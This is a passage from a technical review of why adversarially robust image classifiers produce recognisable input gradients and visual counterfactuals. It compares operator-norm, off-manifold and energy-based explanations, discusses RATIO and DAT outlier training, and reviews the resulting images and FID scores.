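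The gradient of the loss can also change a lot while the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a shallow, very fast ripple to the loss. A sine wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it can change the slope by up to 10 for every colour value. Adversarial training does not strictly exclude such a ripple, because the ripple raises the worst loss within the perturbation budget by at most 0.001 too. A theory of meaningful gradients therefore has to explain why trained networks are smooth, and why they respond to the features people see.

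### Adversarial training as a limit on the Jacobian

Smoothness is the subject of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. Their argument uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, a table with one row per class and one column per colour value, so 10 by 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Row $k$ is the input gradient of class $k$, and a small change $\delta$ to the picture changes the logits by $J\delta$. The largest singular value of the Jacobian is the most that a change of length 1 can move the logits:

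$$\sigma(J) = \max_{\|v\|_2 = 1} \|Jv\|_2$$

Suppose the attacker's whole budget fits inside one of the regions where a ReLU network is linear, and the attacker tries to move the logits as far as possible from their values on the clean picture. Then the best attack achieves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 = \epsilon \, \sigma(J(x))$$

Adding this quantity to the ordinary loss is equivalent to penalizing the Jacobian's largest singular value. The equivalence extends to the attack algorithm. Each round of projected gradient descent multiplies the current perturbation by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, as the power method, a standard numerical procedure, does to find the direction with the largest singular value. Roth and colleagues proved the equivalence for several ways of measuring length, in the limit of very large attack steps.

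Yin and colleagues used this result in 2026 to explain why DAT trains stably. The gradient of any one class is a row of the Jacobian, and no row can be longer than the largest singular value:

$$\|\nabla f_k(x)\|_2 \le \sigma(J(x))$$

The penalty grows in proportion to the budget, so a larger budget should bring shorter gradients.

Roth and colleagues compared adversarial training with a penalty on the singular value, using a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. Both reduced the singular values considerably, and the two networks were equally robust. A cruder penalty on the network's weight matrices, which doesn't depend on the data, had almost no effect. The adversarially trained network also stayed close to linear out to the edge of the perturbation budget used in training, which suggests that the equivalence holds approximately well beyond a single region and that such networks don't have the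 ripple described above. These effects were local, since adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around test pictures but not around random points in the input space.

There are two gaps between this theorem and recognisable gradients. The first is that Roth and colleagues proved it for an attacker who compares clean and perturbed logits, whereas most adversarial training uses cross-entropy. An attack on the cross-entropy pushes the logits in the direction "prediction minus target", which is (−0.16, 0.11, 0.04) for the horse photograph, with its probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. These entries add up to zero apart from rounding, so a change shared by all the logits doesn't affect the attack. Adding the same steep function $g$ to every logit could make the largest singular value arbitrarily large without changing the adversarial loss. Strictly, cross-entropy training can limit the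 gradients of differences between logits, such as deer minus horse, but not those of single logits. In the ImageNet test where single-logit gradients stayed bounded, DAT also used a second loss, which does constrain the common level of the logits.

The other gap is that a singular value measures only a gradient's size, not its content. Dividing all the logits by ten makes every gradient ten times shorter without changing how the pictures look.

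### A two-pixel example

The gradients' content comes from combining the limit on their size with the need to classify correctly. Suppose a picture has two pixels, whose values may be negative. The first is the signal, +1 for a deer and −1 for a horse. The second is noise, and is 0 in every real picture. The classifier computes a score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and outputs "deer" if it is positive. With one score, the Jacobian is a single row, and its largest singular value is the length of the weight vector $(w_1, w_2)$.

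Weights of (1, 5) and (1, 0) both give the deer picture (1, 0) a score of 1 and classify all real pictures correctly, so ordinary training does not favor either. The distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For (1, 5) this is 1/√26, or 0.196, and the shortest route changes the signal pixel by −0.04 and the noise pixel by −0.19. For (1, 0) the distance is 1.0, and the shortest route changes only the signal pixel.

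| Weights | Largest singular value | Distance to boundary | Loss on the clean picture | Loss after an attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 5.10 | 0.196 | 0.31 | 1.74 |
| (0.196, 0.981) | 1.00 | 0.196 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The middle row is the first classifier with its weights scaled down to length 1. Its singular value is as small as that of (1, 0), but its gradient still points almost entirely at the noise pixel. What rules it out is that it wastes its limited length on a pixel that does not help with classification, so its clean loss is almost twice as high. Under an attack of length $\epsilon$, the score of the deer drops to

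$$w_1 - \epsilon \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$$

Any weight on the noise pixel, positive or negative, lowers this. Adversarial training therefore drives $w_2$ to zero, so the gradient points along the signal.

Budgets can also be too large. With a budget of 1.5, the attacker can turn any deer into a horse whatever the two weights are, so the best training can do is set both to zero. The classifier then outputs 50% for every input, and its gradient is zero everywhere.

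### Robustness off the data manifold

In the two-pixel example, all real pictures lie on the horizontal axis. More generally, the manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Moving from a photograph of a horse in one of the few directions along this surface gives another plausible photograph, for instance with the head turned or the light changed. Moving in almost any other direction gives a noisy picture.

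Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute aligned gradients to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the model is more robust to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it. They show that the input gradients of such a model lie approximately on the manifold. A first-order argument gives the idea. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions along the surface, and split the gradient into two parts:

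$$\nabla f = P\,\nabla f + (I-P)\,\nabla f$$

A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ perpendicular to the data manifold can change the score by up to $\epsilon\,\|(I-P)\nabla f\|$, where $P$ projects onto the manifold's tangent space. If no such perturbation changes the score by more than $c$, the off-manifold part of the gradient cannot be longer than $c/\epsilon$. This part makes up 96% of the gradient's squared length for the weights (1, 5) and none of it for (1, 0). Once it is gone, the gradient points from one plausible picture to another, which is why people can recognise the change.

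This theory also suggests why some robustness is desirable in its own right. Srinivas and Bordt show that Bayes-optimal models, which give the true probability of each class, are robust off the manifold. If the off-manifold change is noise unrelated to the class, for example, the true probabilities do not depend on it. Srinivas and Bordt distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, according to how robust a model is on and off the manifold, and find that these regimes differ in both accuracy and alignment. The two-pixel classifier with a budget of 1.5 is an extreme case of excessive robustness, because it is insensitive to the signal as well as the noise. Adversarial training is one of several ways to get off-manifold robustness, and a later section covers experiments that compare them.

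The main difficulty is that nobody can write down $P$ for photographs, so any test needs a stand-in for the manifold. Srinivas and Bordt use the gradients of generative models. A second difficulty is that staying on the manifold does not guarantee a meaningful change. Zaher and colleagues point to several studies that found adversarial examples on the manifold, which off-manifold robustness does not prevent. Plausible changes can also be irrelevant to what defines the class. If anglers often hold the fish in a classifier's training photographs, following the gradient to raise the "fish" score may add an angler and still produce a realistic picture.

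### Logits as energies

A different line of work treats the classifier as an implicit generator of images. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2019 to read the logits as a joint probability density over pictures and labels. In the notation of Yin and colleagues,

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$$

Nobody can compute the normalising constant $Z$, which is a total over all possible pictures and classes. The joint energy $E(x,y)$ is low if the model treats $x$ as a likely picture of class $y$. DAT trains the marginal energy $E(x)$, which is low if the model treats $x$ as a likely picture, whatever its class. Applying Bayes' rule to the joint density gives back the ordinary softmax, so any classifier can be read this way without changing its predictions.

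If the classes are equally common, the gradient of the logit is also the gradient of the log-density of pictures in that class:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x f_y(x)$$

The constant $Z$ disappears from the gradient because it does not depend on the picture. On this reading, following the logit gradient for "deer" increases the picture's density under the model's distribution of deer pictures. If that distribution is close to the distribution of real deer photographs, antlers should appear. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that this is why gradients have visible structure.

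The cross-entropy loss is the difference between the two energies, as Mirza and colleagues pointed out in 2024:

$$L(x,y) = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

The horse photograph has logits of 4, 2 and 1, so its joint energy for "horse" is −4 and its marginal energy is −4.17. The difference is the loss of 0.17 from earlier. An attacker who maximises the loss can raise the joint energy, lower the marginal energy, or both. The toy attack of length 0.5 changed only the deer logit, so the joint energy for "horse" stayed at −4 and the marginal energy dropped to −5.17. The classifier's implicit density is therefore 2.7 times as high for the horse with imperceptible static as for the original photograph. An ordinary classifier's implicit density can be badly wrong very close to real pictures, and following its gradient leads directly to these errors.

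Adversarial training should repair some of this damage. Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that it flattens the energy around real images by lowering the energy of nearby adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues (2022) interpreted it as a biased form of maximum-likelihood training, in which adversarial examples serve as samples from the model. Mirza and colleagues linked robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines late in training, to a growing gap between the marginal energies of clean images and adversarial examples. Yin and colleagues summarise all three papers and built DAT on this line of work.

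The shift argument is a problem here too. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit lowers both energies by the same amount and leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, with or without an attack. A classifier trained on cross-entropy alone may therefore have any density. If its logit gradients are still recognisable, some other part of the training must favour such gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, may implicitly favour small gradients, but they leave the question open.

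They did test whether a better density gives better gradients. Score matching trains a model so that the slope of its log-density agrees with that of the data, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x \log p(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The first term of the score-matching objective favours a density that peaks at real pictures, and the second favours short gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret compared an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier with one trained with this objective added and one trained with the first term reversed. They generated pictures by following each model's logit gradient from random noise, then labelled them with a separately trained classifier. The label matched the intended class for 59% of the pictures from the ordinary classifier, 73% with score matching and 16% with the reverse. The gradients also looked cleaner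 with score matching and noisier with its reverse. None of the generated pictures looked realistic, and score matching lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points.

This experiment supports the energy reading, because changing the density changed the gradients in the expected direction. But the best result, 80%, came from the plain gradient penalty, which does not train the model to fit the density. Srinivas and Fleuret did not explain this. They conjectured, without proof, that adversarial training, which is related to the same kind of penalty, may work similarly to score matching. If a logit gradient reflects the implicit density, it may show what deer look like to the model without showing why the model chose "deer" over "horse". They therefore advised against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers unless the gradients were regularised during training.

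### What the two outlier terms constrain

Energies make it possible to say exactly how RATIO's outlier term differs from DAT's. A classifier meets RATIO's uniform target when all its logits are equal throughout the neighbourhood of each outlier:

$$f_1(z) = f_2(z) = \dots = f_K(z) = c(z)$$

The common value $c(z)$ can be anything, since the softmax ignores it. The marginal energy is then

$$E(z) = -\log\big(K e^{c(z)}\big) = -c(z) - \log K$$

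so it is free as well. With ten classes, a teapot with ten logits of 0 has an energy of −2.3, and one with ten logits of 50 has an energy of −52.3. Both have the lowest possible outlier loss of 2.30. RATIO thus trains the classifier not to prefer any class on a teapot, but a classifier that treats the teapot as a very likely picture satisfies this perfectly well.

The same equation describes RATIO's gradients near outliers. If all the logits equal $c$ throughout the training budget, their gradients all equal $\nabla c$, so the gradient of every class probability is zero. A search that starts from an outlier such as a teapot and maximises the probability of "deer" would then have no gradient to follow until it left the budget.

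DAT's term depends only on the marginal energy. Adding $g(x)$ to all the logits lowers that energy by $g(x)$ and so changes the loss. On the inputs where DAT trains the energy, the loss therefore constrains the common level of the logits, which Srinivas and Fleuret found could be changed freely without such a term.

| Quantity | RATIO | DAT |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between logits near outliers | Trained towards zero | Free |
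| Marginal energy near outliers | Free | Raised for pictures that the search generates from them |
| Marginal energy of real pictures | Free | Trained towards zero |

Since a class's log-probability is its logit plus the marginal energy, the gradient that DAT follows for a counterfactual has two parts:

$$\nabla f_t = \nabla \log \hat p_t - \nabla E$$

The first part makes the picture look more like class $t$ than like the other classes. The second part lowers the energy, which after DAT's training makes the picture look more like a real one. The same split applies to a classifier trained with RATIO or with adversarial training alone, but in those cases the loss doesn't determine what the second part depicts.

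### A model of which pictures occur, not how often

Yin and colleagues proved what DAT's two losses would achieve together in an ideal case. They assume that the search for generated pictures always reaches the lowest energy there is, that the network has enough capacity to represent any function, and that training data are unlimited. The result concerns the support of the data, which is the set of all pictures that can occur at all. For every picture in the support, the optimal logits are

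$$f_y^*(x) = \log p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$$

The proof uses a theorem about the real-versus-generated loss from a 2022 paper by Yin and two colleagues. When that loss is at its optimum, the marginal energy of every real picture is 0, the level at which the two halves of the loss cancel. By the definition of energy, the exponentials of the logits then add up to 1. The softmax divides by this sum, so each probability is the exponential of its logit. The classification loss makes those probabilities equal to the true ones, and taking logarithms gives the result.

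If a blurry picture is a horse with 70% probability and a deer with 30%, its optimal logits are −0.36 and −1.20, and its energy is 0. A sharp photograph of a horse also has an energy of 0, whether the breed is ordinary or very rare. The ideal model therefore learns which pictures can occur but not how often they do. For pictures that cannot occur, Yin and colleagues can show only that the energy is at least 0, which does not determine the individual logits or rule out that some of these pictures have the same energy as real ones.

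Generating counterfactuals seems to depend on knowing the support of the data distribution. Real images have the lowest possible energy, so if the energy is smooth, its gradient is zero at a real image. Minimizing the energy therefore pulls the search towards realistic images only after it has left the support, and only if the energy rises there.

DAT differs from its theory in several ways. On CIFAR-10 the search takes at most 40 or 50 steps, too few to guarantee reaching the lowest energy. Yin and colleagues call this a "crucial gap between theory and practice", and suggest that the short search works like a sampler because different starting pictures lead to different results. Their search also follows the joint energy of a randomly chosen class, whereas the theorem concerns a search on the marginal energy. Finally, the theorem implies that the two losses are fully compatible, but in practice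 there is a trade-off between them. When Yin and colleagues raised the limit on CIFAR-10 from 40 to 50 steps, the Fréchet distance improved from 9.1 to 7.6, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.7%.

The ideal classifier would be useless for making counterfactuals. If a photograph certainly shows a horse, its optimal logit for "deer" is minus infinity, and the same is true of all the nearby photographs that certainly show horses, so there is no gradient to follow toward "deer". Adversarial training keeps gradients bounded, and a logit with a bounded gradient cannot fall from 0 to minus infinity over the finite distance between a deer and a horse. The network therefore does not reach the optimum, which leaves useful gradients between the classes.

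### Checking the theories against outlier-trained classifiers

Limiting the size of gradients can't be the whole explanation, because equally robust classifiers can generate pictures of different quality. In a 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that classifiers trained with adversarial training alone, RATIO and DAT all had a robust accuracy between 75.7% and 76.3%, but the Fréchet distances of the pictures they generated were 28.4, 22.0 and 9.1, respectively. There is also little reason under the operator-norm theorem to expect outliers to help with inliers, since Roth and colleagues found that the effects of adversarial training are local. ACET's robustness on inliers therefore needs another explanation, such as features that outliers and inliers share.

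The off-manifold theory is more relevant to RATIO. If the outlier term removes the effect of patterns unrelated to the classes, the remaining gradient should be cleaner. But it is unclear which manifold the theory should refer to. A teapot photograph is off the manifold of CIFAR-10 pictures but on the manifold of natural photographs. RATIO also makes the classifier insensitive to changes along the manifold of natural photographs, and under the theory, too much of this insensitivity is excessive robustness. The theory also does not distinguish between RATIO's uniform target and DAT's energy loss, although their results differ greatly.

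The energy interpretation best predicts the order of the results. DAT is the only one of these methods that trains the marginal energy, and it generates by far the best pictures. RATIO does not constrain the energy, and its advantage over adversarial training alone disappears on CIFAR-100, where the Fréchet distances were 24.2 and 23.6. But the comparison puts RATIO at a disadvantage, because Yin and colleagues generated the pictures by starting from outliers and following a logit gradient. Outliers are the worst starting points for an ideal RATIO classifier, since all the class gradients there equal $\nabla c$, which its training leaves undetermined. Maximizing RATIO's class probability, starting from inliers, would be a fairer test of how well its counterfactuals explain its decisions.

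The energy interpretation does not explain why adversarial training alone works as well as it does. Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients of the loss in 2018, and these do not depend on the marginal energy, because any shift common to all the logits cancels in the loss. Santurkar and colleagues generated recognisable pictures with a classifier whose training did not constrain the marginal energy. The limit on gradient size and the off-manifold argument can explain why the pictures are recognisable, and training the energy can explain much of the remaining gap in realism. This account fits the results above, though nobody has proved it.

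### Gradients that copy the training picture

Recent work raises a further possibility, in which gradients become recognisable without any manifold. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study datasets so sparse that a network can adjust its loss on each training example independently of the others. They call a classifier normal-aligned if its Jacobian at every training picture $x_i$ has the form

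$$J(x_i) = c_i\, x_i^\top$$

where $c_i$ is a list with one number per class. Every row of the Jacobian is then a multiple of the training picture itself. Walker and colleagues prove that, on sparse data, this form minimises the training loss under a limit on the size of the Jacobian and of the constant terms in the logits. They also prove that it is as robust as possible around the training pictures, among classifiers that meet a condition that excludes constant answers.

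To see why, suppose the second pixel in the two-pixel example is faintly informative, with deer at (1, 0.1) and horses at (−1, −0.1). Among weight vectors of a given length, the one that gives the deer the highest score and puts the boundary furthest away is proportional to (1, 0.1), which is the deer picture itself. Radar engineers use the same principle when they detect a known signal by comparing the input with a copy of that signal.

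This result supports the operator-norm account, since limiting the size of the Jacobian is enough to give the gradient a recognisable shape. The result is harder to reconcile with visual counterfactuals. If all the rows of the Jacobian are multiples of one picture, the gradients for "deer" and "horse" at a photograph of a horse differ only in strength and sign. A small step along either gradient makes the horse more or less vivid but doesn't add antlers. Full alignment would therefore explain gradients that outline the object in the photograph, but not gradients that add features of another class.

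Real image classifiers probably fall in between. When Walker and colleagues trained robust networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, larger networks were more strongly aligned for the same amount of data. On handwritten digits, more data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training pictures) reduced the alignment. The RATIO and DAT classifiers for CIFAR-10 were trained on heavily augmented pictures, which should keep them away from the extreme where a gradient only reproduces its input.

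## What the generated images show on inspection

If these theories are right, a counterfactual for "deer" should look more like a deer to a person, and the simplest test is to look at the images. Augustin and colleagues mainly judged their 2020 counterfactuals this way. Their panels show counterfactuals generated from the same image with several classifiers at increasing perturbation budgets, with the confidence printed beside each result.

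The search uses no separate generator, so any antlers that were not in the original image come from the classifier's gradient. One clear example is enough to show that the classifier associates antlers with "deer". The example does not explain why the classifier labelled the original "horse", because other changes might have raised the deer score almost as much.

A single example does not show how often antlers appear. The main and random panels cannot show this for ordinary pictures either, because both contain only pictures that every classifier got wrong.

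The people who judged the images had designed the method, and they knew the target class and classifier behind each one. An antler in a 32 × 32 image covers a few dozen pixels at most, so a viewer who has just read "deer" may see one where another viewer sees a smudge. This expectation matters less when comparing images that two classifiers produced from the same original for the same target class, because the viewer expects to see the same thing in both.

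### Animals and vehicles on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the robust classifiers added pointed ears, antlers or wheels, depending on the target class, and Augustin and colleagues could already see these features at an l2 budget of 1.0. A change of that size is hard to notice when spread evenly over the picture, but if it is concentrated on 100 pixels, roughly a tenth of the picture, it shifts each colour value by about 15 brightness levels, enough for a faint outline. At a budget of 3.0, the largest they used on small pictures, the shift is about 44 levels. A budget of 1.0 is also at least twice what the attacker could use on inliers during training, so the classifiers had not simply memorised how to respond to attacks of that size.

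ACET, which attacks only outliers during training, also produced class features. This is hard to explain if recognisable gradients come only from resisting attacks on inliers. Hein and colleagues found an early hint of this in 2018, when they trained a handwritten-digit classifier on unmodified digits and attacked noise. Of the classifiers they compared, only this one gave very low confidence to a significant fraction of adversarial digits, though it had never been trained on any. The photographs that ACET used as outliers on CIFAR-10 contain fur, wheels and sky, so the classifier could learn more from them than from noise about which patterns do not identify a class.

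In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues, including two of RATIO's three creators, repeated the inspection with seven CIFAR-10 classifiers from different sources. Using an l2 budget of 2.5, they showed three changes: a car into a truck, a frog into a cat, and an unrelated web picture into a cat. All seven classifiers reached high confidence in the target class, so each picture was formally a valid counterfactual.

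| Classifier's training | What they saw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 97.4% accuracy | No meaningful change |
| Resistance to common corruptions, without adversarial training | No meaningful change |
| Added random noise | Very small changes with few class features |
| Adversarial training with a perceptual distance | Class features with strong artefacts |
| RATIO | Among the two most realistic |
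| Adversarial training with extra data | Good, but less realistic than RATIO |
| The same network, then trained briefly against several kinds of attack | Among the two most realistic |

The classifier trained with random noise withstood l2 attacks at a budget of 0.5 on 71% of the test pictures, more than the perceptual classifier did, yet its counterfactuals contained little that a person would recognise. Robust accuracy is measured close to the original picture, while the counterfactual search goes five times as far. A classifier can apparently resist small changes without having learned what other classes look like.

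The network trained with extra data was considerably larger than RATIO and more robust to l2 attacks, but its images looked less realistic. This also favours training on outliers, though the two classifiers differ in too many other respects to attribute the whole difference to the outliers. Brief training against several kinds of attack also closed the gap in realism, without RATIO's outlier term.

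In another experiment in the same work, Boreiko and colleagues trained seven smaller networks of one design against different attacks. They judged that the one trained against l1 attacks, which concentrate on few pixels, gave the best pictures, and wrote that the Fréchet distances supported their observations. The distances don't support this judgment, because that network's l2 counterfactuals had an average distance of 34.4, worse than those of every other network except the one trained to resist small changes to every pixel value. Perhaps the few printed pictures were unrepresentative, or perhaps people judge pictures differently from the Fréchet distance. Either way, a ranking based on a few rows of pictures is weak evidence when the classifiers are similar.

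### House numbers and larger photographs

The most direct evidence on outlier training comes from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Augustin and colleagues compared two classifiers trained with the same inlier budget of 0.25, one with adversarial training alone and one with RATIO. The two were similarly robust on inliers, but the counterfactuals from adversarial training contained artefacts, while those from RATIO showed digits. This suggests that image quality depends on more than robustness around inliers.

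Digits also suit this kind of test because a viewer can usually tell whether a shape is a 3 or a 5, while a blurry animal is easier to interpret generously. Some of the SVHN pictures were easier than they seem, since a neighbouring digit was already visible at the edge and the search could strengthen it instead of drawing a new one. But both classifiers started from the same pictures, so they had the same advantage.

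It is less clear why the outliers helped, since they added little robustness on SVHN. Attacks on them may still have found strokes and edges that raised the confidence in some digit, and training may then have removed the effect of these fragments, so that only something closer to a whole digit would raise the confidence. The comparison does not test this, and it cannot separate the effect of attacking the outliers from that of training on many more pictures.

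Augustin and colleagues saw no clear difference between adversarial training and RATIO on the larger photographs of Restricted ImageNet. The abstract of their 2020 paper describes RATIO's generative properties as similar to those of adversarial training.

Several things could account for the different results on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The attack on large outliers stopped after ten steps for lack of computing power, so the outlier term may have been too weak to matter. Adversarial training alone gave good pictures at this image size, as Santurkar and colleagues had found in 2019, which leaves less to improve. The l2 budget also causes artefacts on large photographs, which may hide smaller differences between classifiers.

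Later work has not resolved this. The ImageNet classifiers that Boreiko and colleagues compared in 2022 were all trained without outliers. In 2026, Yin and colleagues compared their method on ImageNet with adversarial training but not with RATIO, and their method uses an energy loss instead of RATIO's uniform target. Their results suggest that attacked outliers can greatly improve generated photographs, but give little evidence on whether training for low confidence causes the improvement.

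### Starting from an outlier

When the search changes a photograph of a horse into a deer, it can reuse the legs, body and background. Augustin and colleagues therefore also started the search from outliers, where it has to create more of the target class's features. The target is the class to which the classifier already gives the highest probability, so two classifiers may have different target animals for the same teapot.

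Boreiko and colleagues give a further reason for starting from outliers. A classifier that barely changes an inlier leaves a realistic photograph, which scores well for realism although it explains nothing. An outlier left nearly unchanged does not score well, because it still does not look like a member of the target class.

With adversarial training alone, the confidence printed in these panels rose with the budget before any features of the class appeared, so the classifier could be nearly certain of "dog" while the picture still showed only a teapot. With RATIO, confidence rose as the features appeared, so it was a reasonably good guide to what the picture showed.

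RATIO's delayed rise in confidence follows from its training. Adversarial training never requires low confidence on a teapot, whereas RATIO requires it on the teapot and on any version of it within a distance of 1.0. If training succeeds, the confidence stays near 10% up to that distance and rises only beyond it. Class features become visible on CIFAR-10 at changes of about that size. Underconfidence cannot explain the delay, because temperature rescaling makes RATIO's probabilities more extreme.

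The match between confidence and features may hold best for outliers similar to the training data. The web picture that Boreiko and colleagues turned into a cat came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which RATIO was trained on. A good result on that picture does not guarantee one on, for example, a medical scan or a page of text.

Yin and colleagues also start from outliers when they generate pictures with DAT, but they choose the class themselves. They judge the pictures to have fewer artefacts than those from RATIO or adversarial training, and the Fréchet distances are also lower. However, starting from outliers puts RATIO at a disadvantage, and the comparison does not test whether confidence rises as the class becomes more visible to a person, which is what RATIO's outlier term was meant to achieve.

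### Counterfactuals that fail

Augustin and colleagues reported several kinds of failure, including difficulty with changes between "car" and "truck" on CIFAR-10. This is probably because both have wheels, windows and a similar outline from the side, so no single added feature distinguishes them the way antlers distinguish a deer from a horse. The search would have to change the proportions of the whole vehicle. Such a change is possible, since RATIO was among the better classifiers in a comparison by Boreiko and colleagues that included a car turned into a truck.

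On CIFAR-100, the failures were concentrated in the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". Augustin and colleagues suspected the cause was the many photographs of people in the outlier set. A classifier that compromises between the two halves of the loss will have weak gradients around such images, which would give the search little guidance.

The explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that anyone would find it hard to tell whether a face 15 pixels wide belongs to a girl or a woman. A classifier trained without outliers might therefore fail on these classes as well. Retraining RATIO on an outlier set without people would tell the two explanations apart. If the people in the outlier set are the cause, the set should be checked against the list of classes before it is used. Yin and colleagues did this on ImageNet, keeping only outliers whose labels did not overlap with any class.

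Some counterfactuals reached high confidence without showing any features of the class. Robust classifiers still have adversarial examples. For about 20% of CIFAR-10 pictures, a change of length 0.5 or less can turn the adversarially trained classifier's answer from correct to wrong, and people generally see no class features in changes that small. The main panels may contain a higher proportion of such cases because they use pictures that the classifiers already got wrong.

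The remaining failures, the transparent objects and repeated dog heads on large photographs, involve the distance rather than the classifier. Augustin and colleagues blamed the l2 budget, and a small calculation supports them. Suppose a dog head can be added at any of $m$ places, and each adds to the dog score in proportion to the length of the change there. If the budget is split equally, the total gain, relative to putting everything into one head, is

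$$m^{\,1-1/p}$$

where $p$ is 2 for the l2 length. Four faint heads then raise the score twice as much as one solid head, so the search has a reason to paint several transparent dogs. With the l1.5 budget that Boreiko and colleagues introduced, the advantage falls to 1.6, and with l1 it disappears. Real scores do not add up this neatly, since a classifier may gain little from a second head once it is confident, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

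Boreiko and colleagues measured how much of the change falls on the object, using photographs in which every pixel of the object is marked. In an extreme example, where they turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the l2 changes lay on average 78 pixels from the dog in an image 224 pixels wide, while the l1.5 changes lay about 3 pixels away. Over 2,048 photographs, they also scored how well the changed area matched the object, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The l1.5 changes scored 0.38 and the l2 changes 0.35, so the sparser l1.5 budget helped only slightly by this measure.

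The l1.5 budget did not remove all such artefacts. In a random panel of ImageNet photographs, an attempt to change a flagpole into a crutch produced a ghostly crutch over the pole. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the rest of the scene, a lighthouse and the sea, had no sensible place for one. In the same panel, changing a compass into a digital watch added digits that fitted well into the dial, though the budget was too small to change the whole object.

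The clearest failure was a soccer ball that should have become a tennis ball. Its pixels are nearly all black or white. White turns yellow only if the blue value drops almost to zero, and black only if red and green rise almost to one. The largest l1.5 budget in the panel, 100, allows about 1,000 colour values to change by their full range, because 100 to the power of 1.5 is 1,000. A ball 100 pixels wide covers nearly 8,000 pixels. The same budget would allow some 32,000 values to change by a tenth of their range, which explains why texture is easy to change but colour is hard. Even at this budget, the confidence stayed below 80%, whereas successful counterfactuals typically reached 97% or more, so the low confidence was a sign that the change had failed.

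Small images are easier to change convincingly. Boreiko and colleagues used a network they had briefly trained against several kinds of attack to alter randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, and the results were realistic even for pairs of classes as different as "deer" and "bird" or "ship" and "cat". The changes were often subtle and mostly in the right place, although parts of the original sometimes remained visible and some images did not reach the target class.

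Boreiko and colleagues attribute failed counterfactuals to imperfect classifiers rather than to the method. This is right when the classifier has learned the wrong feature, for instance when an angler's fingers appear in a counterfactual for a fish, but not for the transparent dogs, since the same classifier produces different pictures under l1, l1.5 and l2 budgets. A viewer cannot tell from one picture whether an odd feature comes from the classifier or the budget. Repeating the search with a different distance helps, because a feature that persists is more likely to come from the classifier.

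## Measured effects of training on outliers

Example images are a poor way to measure how much the outlier term adds to adversarial training, though they can show that a robust classifier has learned what antlers look like. Augustin and colleagues measured the term's effect on confidence in 2020. Yin and colleagues repeated some of those tests in 2026 and also measured its effect on image quality.

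### What the Fréchet distance measures

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures. Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, turns each picture into a list of 2,048 features. The calculation then fits a Gaussian distribution to each set and measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \operatorname{trace}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

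$\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real pictures' features, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the generated pictures' features. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the feature measures how strongly a picture shows antlers, and real deer photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, then generated pictures with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation have a distance of 1. A generator that produces the same perfect deer every time, with a feature value of 5, has the right mean but no spread, so its distance is 4.

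To judge generation, Yin and colleagues use the measure to compare 50,000 pictures generated from outliers with the whole training set. To judge counterfactuals, they compare altered training pictures only with real pictures of the target class, as an earlier version of their paper, *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025), explains. The counterfactual score is the average of this distance over all classes.

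The Fréchet distance describes a whole set, so it doesn't measure the quality of any one counterfactual. It is also too high when computed from few pictures, so a class-wise distance cannot be compared with a distance over all classes. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026), a study of image generators, therefore also reports a "lower-bias alternative" called CMMD, a version of the Fréchet distance for small patches, and a recall score for variety. The only other measure Yin and colleagues report is the Inception Score, which differs little between the CIFAR-10 classifiers (9.58 for adversarial training alone, 9.61 for RATIO and 9.92 for DAT).

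The class-wise distance has a further problem for counterfactuals because it ignores the starting picture. A program that replaced a photograph of a horse with a stored photograph of a deer would score almost perfectly, although a counterfactual should keep as much of the original picture as possible. A large budget enforces this only loosely.

### Generated pictures on CIFAR

The controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 uses one network design, WideResNet-34-10, for every method:

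| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 92.34% | 75.73% | 33.04 |
| RATIO | 92.23% | 76.25% | 21.96 |
| DAT, same strong distortions for both losses | 92.68% | 75.93% | 15.35 |
| DAT, mild distortions for the real-versus-generated loss | 91.86% | 75.66% | 9.07 |

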